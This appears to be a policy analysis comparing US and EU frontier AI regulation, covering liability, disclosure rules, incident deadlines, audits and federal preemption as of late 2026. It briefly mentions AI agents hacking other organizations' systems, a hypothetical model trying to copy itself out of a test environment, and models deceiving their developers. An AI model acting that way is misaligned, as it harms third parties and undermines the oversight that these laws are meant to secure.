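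The company may also be unable to pay. If the developer in the blackout case had only $100 million, its victims would recover at most a sixth of their $600 million in losses. The threat of a lawsuit would also give the developer less reason to prevent the blackout. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and would reduce the chance of the blackout from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying because it prevents an expected $6 million of damage (1% of $600 million). But the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so the safeguard saves it only $1 million on average, and a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

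Even the richest companies might not have enough money to pay for the worst disasters. If an engineered virus killed 100,000 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help pay for smaller disasters, and insurers might inspect developers before covering them. American nuclear power companies need insurance and a license, and Congress limits their liability for a major accident.

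Liability is a reasonable substitute for licensing when victims can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it, as when a chatbot defames someone, but a poor one when the harm might be a pandemic.

A license can also weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court found that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law suits over its safety. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both licensing and a right to sue, but did not say whether a company could use its license as a defense.

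### Hawley's later bills

Hawley has continued to propose both government testing and liability. In September 2025, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing advanced models, and he and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI. Hawley argued that parents should be able to sue over harm from AI just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. In a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's sponsors said that AI chatbots had contributed to the deaths of several teenagers. They also stressed that the bill does not tell companies what steps to take when they develop AI.

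The bill would let individuals, groups of victims, and federal and state attorneys general sue a developer for designing its product badly, failing to warn about a danger or breaking a promise about the product. For a design claim, the victim would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. This may be possible when a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, since the developer could have made it end the conversation. It would be harder when a frontier model has a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to remove.

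Durbin and Hawley's bill partly addresses the problem of insolvency. If a developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, a company that deploys its AI could be liable in its place, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The deploying company could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would help victims, but a clinic that used a bankrupt startup's chatbot might have to pay for harm caused by a design it had no part in. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, and let states keep or pass stronger protections.

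On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, after OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. Victims of hacking can already sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they lose at least $5,000. But they generally have to show that the defendant acted intentionally, and a company may not know that its agent is breaking into a system.

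The new bill would partly close this gap. MeriTalk reports that it would apply the hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is close to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, but without the $500 million threshold. The penalties could be criminal, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of big AI companies. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove recklessness or missing safeguards.

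Courts may reach some of these questions before Congress does. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access law. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and is asking the court, among other things, to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. Such an order would be close to a licensing requirement.

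## What developers must disclose, and who checks it

If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she can't challenge the AI tool behind the decision unless she knows the bank used one. A clinic can't judge whether a model is safe for its patients if the developer withholds the test results, and a regulator can't investigate an accident that nobody reports.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for companies to inform all of these people, at least in outline. The EU AI Act also requires this, in far more detail. SB 1047 would have required developers to report mainly to the attorney general, though they would also have had to publish a redacted copy of their safety plans.

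### Chatbots and deepfakes

The framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would give users a right to "affirmative notice" that they are dealing with AI. AI system providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required companies that sell chatbots, avatars or AI agents to design them so that people learn at the start of the first conversation that they are talking to a machine. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company can skip the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but it should interpret this exception narrowly.

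The rule is harder to apply to AI agents, because a restaurant that takes a call from someone's agent is not the agent's user. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines require the agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. It must repeat this at important steps, such as when it asks for authorization.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that provides an image generator must put a machine-readable mark in the generator's output, with exceptions for things like routine editing. A business that publishes a deepfake, such as an advertising agency, must also label it in a way people can see or hear without special software. A satirical film needs a disclosure too, but one that doesn't spoil the film. Businesses must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance (running a spell-checker doesn't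 count) or an editor has taken responsibility for it.

Under the EU AI Act, someone who makes a fake video of a politician taking a bribe and posts it for fun doesn't have to label it, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The file should still contain a hidden mark unless the person has removed it, but viewers would need software to find it. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would leave the same gap, because its wording applies to providers and a watermark can be invisible.

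It is too early to tell how well the marks work. Generators on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to add them.

SB 1047 had no rule on either subject. Wiener left deepfakes to other bills.

### What the public could look up

Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted the oversight body to run a public database of models and systems, with reports of significant incidents and of failures that caused harm. A journalist could have counted the incidents at each company, and a hospital could have looked up a model before buying it. The senators did not discuss what the body should withhold, but a full account of how someone got a model to help with a weapon might help others do the same.

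The EU's public database covers high-risk systems instead of incidents. The company in Milan will have to register its hiring tool there. A company that considers its tool exempt from the high-risk rules must register it too, although the EU has shortened the form. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

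Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Those that sign the Code of Practice must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, according to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That condition gives developers some room to argue that they don't need to publish these summaries.

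SB 1047 would have given developers less discretion over what to disclose. The California Legislature's enrolled text required every developer of a covered model to publish its safety protocol conspicuously and republish it within 30 days of any material change. Developers could redact passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Trade secrets are a broad category, but the attorney general could request the unredacted version and might have caught a developer that redacted too much. The bill also banned false or materially misleading statements about the protocol.

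Under SB 1047, Californians could have read about the tests a developer planned to run on a model, but not necessarily the results. The developer would have had to keep the results and send its assessment of the model's dangers to the attorney general.

### People affected by decisions

Under the framework's consumer pillar, a bank, for example, would have to tell a loan applicant when it used AI to make a decision about her, particularly an adverse one, and she would have a right to human review.

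In the EU, she would have to combine two laws to get roughly the same protection. One is the AI Act, which would let her ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

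The bank could explain its refusal without reconsidering it. For a review, the applicant would need the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which generally lets people demand human involvement when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Banks used to argue that a credit score was only an input to a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

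AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, points out a weakness in the right to an explanation. A company can claim that its tool falls under an exception to the high-risk category, and if the claim is wrong and nobody corrects it, the applicant gets no explanation. The registration duty helps a little, because officials can see which companies have claimed an exception and ask for their reasoning.

The right may also have little effect for another year, because it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains the right, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

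A shop that uses AI to read its customers' emotions must already tell them so, but it doesn't have to tell them why.

The senators also wanted consumers to control how AI systems use their personal data. The GDPR already lets Europeans see their data, correct mistakes and often have the data deleted. The exception for using sensitive data to find and correct bias had covered only the makers of high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus extended it to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. The senators' rule would probably need a similar exception.

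Blumenthal and Hawley asked for "strict limits" on generative AI for children but didn't specify any. Those limits could include a minimum age of 13 for chatbots or a ban on AI companions for everyone under 18. The EU AI Act bans AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, and the GDPR requires a parent's consent before many online services can process a young child's data. Neither law sets a minimum age for using a chatbot.

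SB 1047 would not have entitled Californians to notice, an explanation or a review when an AI tool rejected them.

### Customers and researchers

Under the framework, developers would give users and companies that deploy AI a single disclosure about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, written in "simple, comprehendible" terms. It would be hard to write one document for both, because a student using a chatbot needs a few sentences, while a company building a medical product on the same model needs something closer to an engineering manual.

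The EU AI Act requires developers to prepare documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on their models, and it covers each requirement in a separate annex (EU-OSHA, 2024). SB 1047 would not have required developers to give their business customers any documentation.

Independent researchers would have gained most from the framework, because the senators wanted developers to give them the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. It is unclear whether this meant training data, test results or access to the model itself. Someone studying whether a model gives worse medical advice to women might learn much more from asking it thousands of questions than from its training data.

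The EU AI Act itself gives independent researchers no such right. Under the Code, outside evaluators can get deep access to a model, including its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But a university researcher who only suspects a problem can't demand the same access. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but not to give researchers the records.

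### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Regulators need to hear about accidents quickly, and this is where the texts are easiest to compare. The framework would make incident reporting a condition of a license but gives no deadline. SB 1047 had a single deadline of 72 hours. The EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into four deadlines:

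| What happened | The framework | EU Code | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None stated | 2 days | 72 hours |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | None stated | 5 days | 72 hours |
| A death | None stated | 10 days | 72 hours, if the event also raised the risk of a critical harm |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | None stated | 15 days | Often no duty to report |

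A developer gets ten days to report a death but only two to report a power cut, probably because a failing power grid can endanger many more people within hours, while it can take a while to work out whether a chatbot contributed to somebody's death.

SB 1047's deadline looks stricter than most of the EU's, but it applied to fewer events. Developers had to report an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example through theft of the model or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The infrastructure and theft cases in the table would usually meet this test. If a model had caused one patient's death through bad medical advice, the developer would probably not have had to report it.

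On the other hand, SB 1047 might have covered some failures that did no damage. Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a test environment and a firewall stops it. The attempt could have counted as autonomous behavior that increased the risk of a critical harm, and the developer would have had three days to report it. Under the Code, it would probably be a "near miss", and the developer might have to update its report on the model, but only within a "reasonable" time.

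Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. The Code's deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and SB 1047's from when it learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several days passed before anyone identified it as responsible, so even a two-day deadline would not have produced an early report.

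The first incident report under the Code can be incomplete. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with its analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Companies that sell high-risk systems have similar deadlines to report serious incidents under the European Commission's *Article 73*, with two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The default is 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. In its draft guidance, the Commission proposed that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules use this procedure only for violations of fundamental rights, so that they don't have to report the same accident twice.

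### Audits and outside tests

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can check it in two ways. An auditor examines whether a company did what it promised, while an evaluator tests the model. If a developer promised ten tests and ran all ten, the auditor will be satisfied even if the tests were poor. An evaluator might find a dangerous ability that all ten missed, but testing the model would not show whether the company protects its whistleblowers.

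Blumenthal and Hawley gave the audits to the oversight body. They also wanted testing before release, but did not specify who should do it.

Under SB 1047, developers would have had to hire a private auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and signed a report assessing the company's internal controls and listing any violations. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy. A state agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to write binding rules to keep auditors independent, so the first year's auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important could have faced penalties.

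The EU Code requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. The evaluators must have the right expertise and must not depend on the developer, financially or otherwise. The developer must give them enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. The developer may not store or analyze what the evaluators type into the model without their permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass their tests.

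A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified ones after a reasonable search. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes these two exceptions in a comparison of eight developers.

The first exception shouldn't cover the most advanced models. A model qualifies only if it doesn't score materially higher than the older one on tests of general ability or dangerous abilities, and developers usually release a flagship model because it scores higher. The second exception is more worrying because few people can test a model for help with bioweapons, and the developer initially decides whether a candidate is good enough. The developer must start looking for an evaluator early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days,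 and must justify the lack of one to the AI Office. It must also treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Grading their own homework

Developers objected to this part of the Code even with the exceptions. CSIS reports that industry thought it went beyond the EU Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

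The companies have a good case on the narrow legal point, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do it internally. Some in the industry also wanted the Code to count other kinds of outside scrutiny, such as rewards for people who find flaws after release. Giving outsiders access to a version without safeguards also creates a security risk, because any of them might leak it. The Code directs developers to consider this risk when they arrange access.

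Bengio's argument is stronger on the substance. A developer's own staff usually know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to release it and that decides when they have tested enough. Rewards for finding flaws after release come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download. Outside evaluators will also miss things, as they may have done with Fable, which is a reason to use several and not to read too much into a clean result.

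American legislators have not agreed on whether to require outside evaluation either. Illinois requires it, while California's later law, SB 53, only requires developers to disclose whether they used it. CSIS also worries that legal duties for evaluators could deter independent researchers, and SB 1047's penalties for auditors might have had that effect.

### How good the disclosures have been

The evidence so far is mostly about completeness. CSIS cites three ratings of the leading developers:

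- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.
- A tracker of the promises companies made at the Seoul summit gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.
- SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave its best performer 34% and described every company's practices as weak or very weak.

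These grades are low, but the organizations that gave them want stricter safety practices, and other people might judge the same documents differently. Outsiders also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully but doesn't publish the results can look much like one that doesn't test.

Researchers at Oxford reached a more favorable result in 2025 when they compared several companies' published safety frameworks with the Code and found that the two largely covered the same measures. Both findings can be true, because a framework can address every subject in the Code and still set lenient limits or describe tests too vaguely for anyone to tell whether the company ran them. SB 1047 sought to address this vagueness by requiring that an outsider be able to tell whether a company had followed its protocol.

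These ratings don't measure whether the companies' published disclosures were true. Checking that requires comparing the disclosures with internal records, as SB 1047's auditors would have done and as the AI Office has been able to do since August 2026.

Evidence about the accuracy of incident reports is even scarcer, partly because developers that follow the Code send the reports to the authorities and don't have to publish them. The senators' public database would at least have let outsiders compare a company's reports with news stories and court records to see what was missing.

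## Which ideas later laws adopted and which they dropped

The framework, the EU AI Act and SB 1047 all call for developers to report accidents. This is weak evidence that one borrowed from another, because legislators could easily think of the idea on their own. A shared provision that was more unusual would be stronger evidence.

Copied wording is much better evidence that one law drew on another. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress uses language from California's AI laws. A shared author is nearly as good evidence. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the California law that followed it, and Hawley and Blumenthal followed their framework with a bill. Two laws may also have a common source, such as Biden's executive order, which many American bills draw on.

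The European Commission proposed its risk tiers for AI uses in April 2021, more than two years before the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, so the framework can't have inspired them. The senators may have taken the idea of "high-risk situations" from the Commission's proposal, but the phrase was common in AI policy by 2023.

### A common source or a Brussels effect

CSIS doubts that the "Brussels effect," law professor Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules to other countries, explains why American and European rules for frontier models are similar. It compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including six state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, and found four measures in all of them: developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and reduce those risks. CSIS concludes that the regimes evolved together between late 2023 and 2025. If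 any document came first, CSIS thinks it was Executive Order 14110, whose compute threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators and American legislators.

Biden's executive order came just early enough to have influenced the EU AI Act, whose negotiators reached their deal less than six weeks later. The European Parliament had already adopted duties for general-purpose models in June 2023, so those duties can't have come from the order. At most, the order influenced how the EU decides which models get the strictest duties, and even there the EU's computing threshold is ten times lower.

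CSIS also points to overlap in the people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. This overlap shows that ideas could easily have crossed the Atlantic, but not in which direction. The California report came out in June 2025, the Code in July, and Newsom signed a new law in September.

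GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) gives Europe a larger role. It treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an apparently coordinated set that is moving American regulation toward something like the EU Act. It also finds a federal draft based on those laws "striking" in its similarity to the EU's rules, because both define a product, require a check before sale and make companies report accidents. This argument relies on resemblance, and the comparison is partly mismatched because the European check it describes is the self-assessment for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, whereas the federal draft is about frontier models.

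Shared details that legislators would be unlikely to choose independently are better evidence of borrowing. The best example here is the threshold of 10^26 operations used to train a model. Nothing special happens to a model at that threshold, yet the number is in Biden's order, SB 1047, the later laws in California and New York, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and the FRONTIER Act now before the House. American legislators who were copying the EU would probably have chosen its threshold of 10^25 and given an official the power to add smaller models, and they might also have covered violations of fundamental rights, but they did none of these things.

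The change in California's deadline for reporting incidents is weak evidence of European influence. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours, while its successor normally gives them 15 days, which is also the EU's longest deadline. But half a month is a natural period to choose, so the match may be a coincidence.

Little evidence suggests that the framework itself influenced the states. CSIS notes that OpenAI was openly calling for licensing in 2023, so even that idea was not the senators' alone.

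### What California, New York and Illinois kept

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing one, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions, with summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework every year that covers risks from models used only internally. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

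In FPF's *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum lists what Wiener gave up to get this far:

- the requirement to be able to shut a model down
- precautions before training begins
- annual outside audits
- the 72-hour deadline
- penalties tied to the cost of training

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duties on computing clusters. The most important provision it dropped was the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risks and summarize what it found, but sets no general safety standard that the model must meet.

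This is close to the deterrence model that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it drops Anthropic's rule that a developer would share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation in the blackout example would have been $15 million.

The revenue test changes who has the main duties. Suppose a startup has raised $5 billion from investors, earns $100 million a year and spends $300 million on computing to train a model above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have treated it like any other developer of a covered model. Under SB 53, it has to publish the report and disclose incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework until its revenue grows. The revenue test does avoid a defect of SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold, which would have weakened as computing got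 cheaper.

SB 53 kept whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. These were the parts of SB 1047 that some of its opponents had liked.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. That version banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to FPF. It also covered cheap models made by distillation, a provision CSIS attributes to alarm over DeepSeek-R1. Legislators later removed that provision, probably because a company could have avoided it by making an equally capable small model another way.

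Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. The final law has the same compute and revenue tests as California's. It kept the 72-hour deadline, with 24 hours for imminent danger, but dropped the whistleblower protections, an omission CSIS calls a missed opportunity. It also provides for an oversight office, which California gave up when Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division.

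Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires outside audits every year. No other American jurisdiction does this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators removed one from RAISE. Both states only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*, so nobody knows yet whether they will find anything that a company's own staff would have missed.

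California may also require audits by then. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill that would require large developers to devote a set share of their research to safety and have an independent party verify it.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the bill that most clearly builds on their framework. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Those that did not comply would be barred from releasing their models and would owe at least $1 million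 for each day of violation.

Unlike a license, the program does not make release depend on the department's findings. The bill only requires a company to take part and supply information before it releases a model. The company in the earlier example, whose model can break into power stations, could join the program in March and give the department everything it asks for. Even if the department reported in May that the model was dangerous, the company could still release it on 1 June as planned.

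The senators seem to have postponed licensing rather than abandoned it. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". The plan would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to draw up options including nationalization, which was not in the framework.

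Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* presents the bill as an attempt to base later rules on tests instead of marketing claims or speculation. Testing first answers a fair criticism of the framework, which proposed licensing models without defining what made one safe. It also means that for the first year or so, the government would have no new power to stop the dangers it learned about.

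The bill is narrower than the framework in other respects. GPT-4 is below its threshold, and police facial recognition would be too. The bill still covers civil liberties and jobs, because "adverse AI incidents" include a significant erosion of either, but it is hard to imagine how a laboratory would test a single model's effect on the labor market.

As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill after it went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

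### The federal bills of late 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started from the state laws. They released a long discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The textual link is fairly clear. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft departed from the state laws in two places: it did not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and it did not count a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident. The July bill has both.

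The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers. All developers above 10^26 operations would publish reports on new models and report incidents. Large developers, those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million, would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The very largest, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and $5 billion in revenue, would need an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private body that continuously checks their safety.

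Under that version, the outcome might be different for the power-station model. If the verifier concluded on 20 April that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have until 23 April to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on 1 May, lasting until 15 June, and then a final order lasting another 90 days. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Release would still be the default, as in the EU, but the government could act before 1 June.

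The verifier's ordinary task would be harder, because the verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a standard, which the 2023 framework lacked, but a private firm would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

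The MONITOR Act is the bill closest to the framework's first pillar. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that private verifiers would do much of the checking.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The government would test models itself, both before internal use and before release, with evaluators working inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block dangerous ones. Officials could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. None of the three plans from 2021 to 2024 had anything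 like that.

The SAFE AI Act deals with the gap exposed by OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which happened before release. Most of its rules would not take effect for 18 months, but the Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately.

As of 5 December 2026, none of these bills is law. The original FRONTIER Act is in committee, the MONITOR Act was introduced two days ago, and the SAFE AI Act has not been introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Trahan had published a summary of her changes but no bill text. The present Congress ends on 3 January, when its unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need Republican votes to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas a final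 law should contain.

### Federal floors and ceilings

Any federal AI law will have to settle what happens to the state laws. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law by setting either a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more. If Congress had made it a ceiling, higher state minimums would be void.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year block on state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. The July FRONTIER Act was more targeted and would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the act covered existing laws, but Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind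 of law it was aimed at. Most of their content would have survived in the federal act, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office described it as "federalized".

By November, Trahan had switched to a federal minimum standard that would displace only weaker state laws. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts also would not preempt stronger state laws.

The case for a federal ceiling on state rules concerns companies that operate in every state. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on 1 December that some state online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected to the three-year block because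 "three years is a lifetime in AI". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups expressed the fear that Congress would replace strong state rules with weak federal ones (ARI, 2026).

Schruers's argument is good where state laws contradict each other, but weaker for the frontier laws, because a company can meet both RAISE's 72-hour deadline and SB 53's 15-day deadline by reporting within 72 hours. If federal law set only a floor, though, the strictest large state would in practice determine much of the national rule, and people who dislike California's politics may object to that.

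The companies disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Its draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as strong. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

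### Where each idea stands

This table shows whether later American law adopted each of the main ideas. "Enacted" means that at least one state has passed a law that includes the idea, even if that law has not yet taken effect.

| Idea | Which plans had it | Status in December 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The framework | Proposed again | MONITOR Act |
| Dedicated regulator | The framework, the EU Act, early SB 1047 | Enacted in New York; proposed again federally | RAISE's oversight office; FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts |
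| Compute thresholds | The EU Act, SB 1047 | Enacted | California and New York, at 10^26 operations |
| Published safety frameworks | SB 1047; summaries under the EU Code | Enacted | California, New York, Illinois |
| Incident reports | All three | Enacted | California, New York, Illinois |
| Audits | The framework, SB 1047 | Enacted in Illinois; dropped in California and New York | SB 315, from 2028 |
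| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 | Dropped by the states; proposed again | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Cluster-operator duties | SB 1047 | Dropped | S. 2938 asks only for monitoring proposals |
| Private suits | The framework | Proposed again | AI LEAD Act |
| High-risk-use rules | The framework, the EU Act | Enacted in Colorado, then narrowed; proposed again | Senator Cantwell's plan |
| Export controls | The framework | In force through regulations; stricter limits proposed again | Chip bills in Congress |

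Most of the ideas that became law were ones that leading companies had already accepted. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so a legal requirement to do so adds little burden. CSIS also finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice have become law, while more demanding ones have failed.

Rules for high-risk uses have made less progress. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington revived them in October with a plan for human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way to challenge decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her plan closely resembles the consumer pillar of Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework and, like that pillar, is so far an outline.

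### Why licensing disappeared and came back

No American legislature has enacted a license for AI developers, probably partly for practical reasons. California could add incident reports to the work of its emergency services office, but to license models it would have needed staff who could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Wiener never proposed a license, but opponents still attacked SB 1047, and its veto gave legislators who wanted to pass a bill good reason to ask for less. In Washington, the Trump administration opposed nearly all such rules until 2026.

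Then AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, and the administration began deciding which models companies could release. Once officials were approving models without a licensing law, a bill requiring approval looked less radical. Schiff has also argued that voluntary promises fail because a company that slows down for safety falls behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Companies could have made the same complaint in 2023, but fewer people were paying attention then.

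Some in the industry have also changed their positions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models it considered unsafe. The draft bill his company was circulating in October was more cautious, requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to stop a model, much as California's attorney general would have had to under SB 1047.

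Licensing has also returned, but in a form the senators did not propose. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers instead of developers. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, traces this idea to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, five months before the framework. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues against simply paying the government to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet.

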